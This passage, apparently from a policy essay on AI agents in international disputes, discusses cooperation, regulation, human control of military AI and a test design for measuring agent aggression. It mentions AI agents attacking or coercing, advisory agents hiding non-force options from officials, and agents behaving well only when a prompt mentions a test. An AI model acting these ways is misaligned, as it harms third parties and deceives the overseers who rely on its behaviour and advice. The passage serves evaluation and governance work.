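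This kind of conditional cooperation is the only response an owner can adopt alone. It requires repeated dealings, a way to recognise attacks and the ability to survive the first one. If a single surprise attack could decide the outcome, the owner has to make that attack less effective, for example with better defences. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly calls for AI systems that neither use coercive tactics nor are susceptible to them.

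Owners can also agree to restrain their agents. The contracts in Christoffersen and colleagues' experiments were unbreakable, but real owners can secretly change a prompt. An agreement would therefore have to cover things the other side can check, such as where ships are. A mediator may help too. In the high-stakes scenarios of *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which include military escalation, models failed to choose the best action for the group 39% of the time, and mediation worked best of the remedies tested.

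Regulation doesn't require owners to trust each other, and it spares a restrained company from competing with unrestrained ones under the same law. It works best within a country, where courts can impose penalties. In markets, the regulator also has to keep restraint from turning into collusion. Hostile states usually have no authority above them that could enforce such rules, so they have to rely mainly on conditional cooperation and agreements that both sides can verify.

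### Rules for military agents

Much of the debate about military AI concerns who makes the final decision. In November 2023, US Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks said of American policy on autonomous weapons, "There is always a human responsible for the use of force" (quoted in War Room, 2024). In April 2026, ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* urged Congress to set a legal minimum for human involvement in decisions to use lethal force. The paper accepts that autonomy is valuable when decisions must be fast or communications fail. But those are also the conditions in which AI models are most fragile and no human can stop a mistake.

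A human decision-maker offers less protection if an AI system has already narrowed the choices. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* argues that advisory systems shape a decision before the human is involved, and that their recommendations are hard to check under time pressure. It warns that the Pentagon is moving to widespread use of such systems without adequate safeguards. ANU's *AI Automated Systems and Resort to Force Decision Making* (2025) adds that automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without question, can make people less likely to use and maintain their own judgement.

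An advisory agent's objective matters even when a human makes the final decision, because the agent selects the options the human sees. An official offered three kinds of blockade is responsible for the choice, but may never learn that arbitration was possible. A rule could require the agent to include at least one option without force and to disclose its objective.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that general-purpose AI models in defence should have to comply with the same kind of assurance frameworks as other safety-critical systems, and that looser standards lead to a race to the bottom.

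### Testing several objectives before deployment

Before deploying an agent, its owner could test it under several objectives and see how much its aggression changes. For the fishing dispute, the design might be:

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Objective | No stated goal; "on our terms"; get ahead of the neighbour; target of 50 alone; full rewritten instruction |
| Neighbour | Cooperative; retaliates when attacked; exploits weakness |
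| Mention of a test | Yes; no |

This gives 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 combinations. With 30 runs of each, the owner would need 900 runs, 180 for each objective. Those 180 runs are enough to estimate an attack rate near 50% to within about 7 percentage points. They reveal much less about rare disasters, because an agent that never launched a major attack in 180 runs could still do so about 1.7% of the time.

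The model version and the scenario should stay the same throughout, and reviewers who don't know the objective should count the attacks and threats. They should also record the government's catch, since an objective that prevents attacks but loses half the catch will probably be rejected at its first review. They should record the third country's losses too, since an objective could protect the catch merely by shifting the harm to that country.

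If the agent attacks under "on our terms" but rarely under the new instruction, the wording affects its aggression. If it attacks about equally often under all five objectives, the owner should choose another model or give this one less power. If it behaves well only when the prompt mentions a test, the good results are weak evidence of how it will behave in deployment.

The owner also needs to vary the scenario. The study presented by MATS used 5 to 10 trial scenarios to predict how models would behave in new ones, and the predictions explained about half of the variation on average (R² = 0.51). That is accurate enough to help reject a bad agent, but not to guarantee that an agent is good. Matlin likewise argues that a wargame can expose failures but is not itself a safety case.
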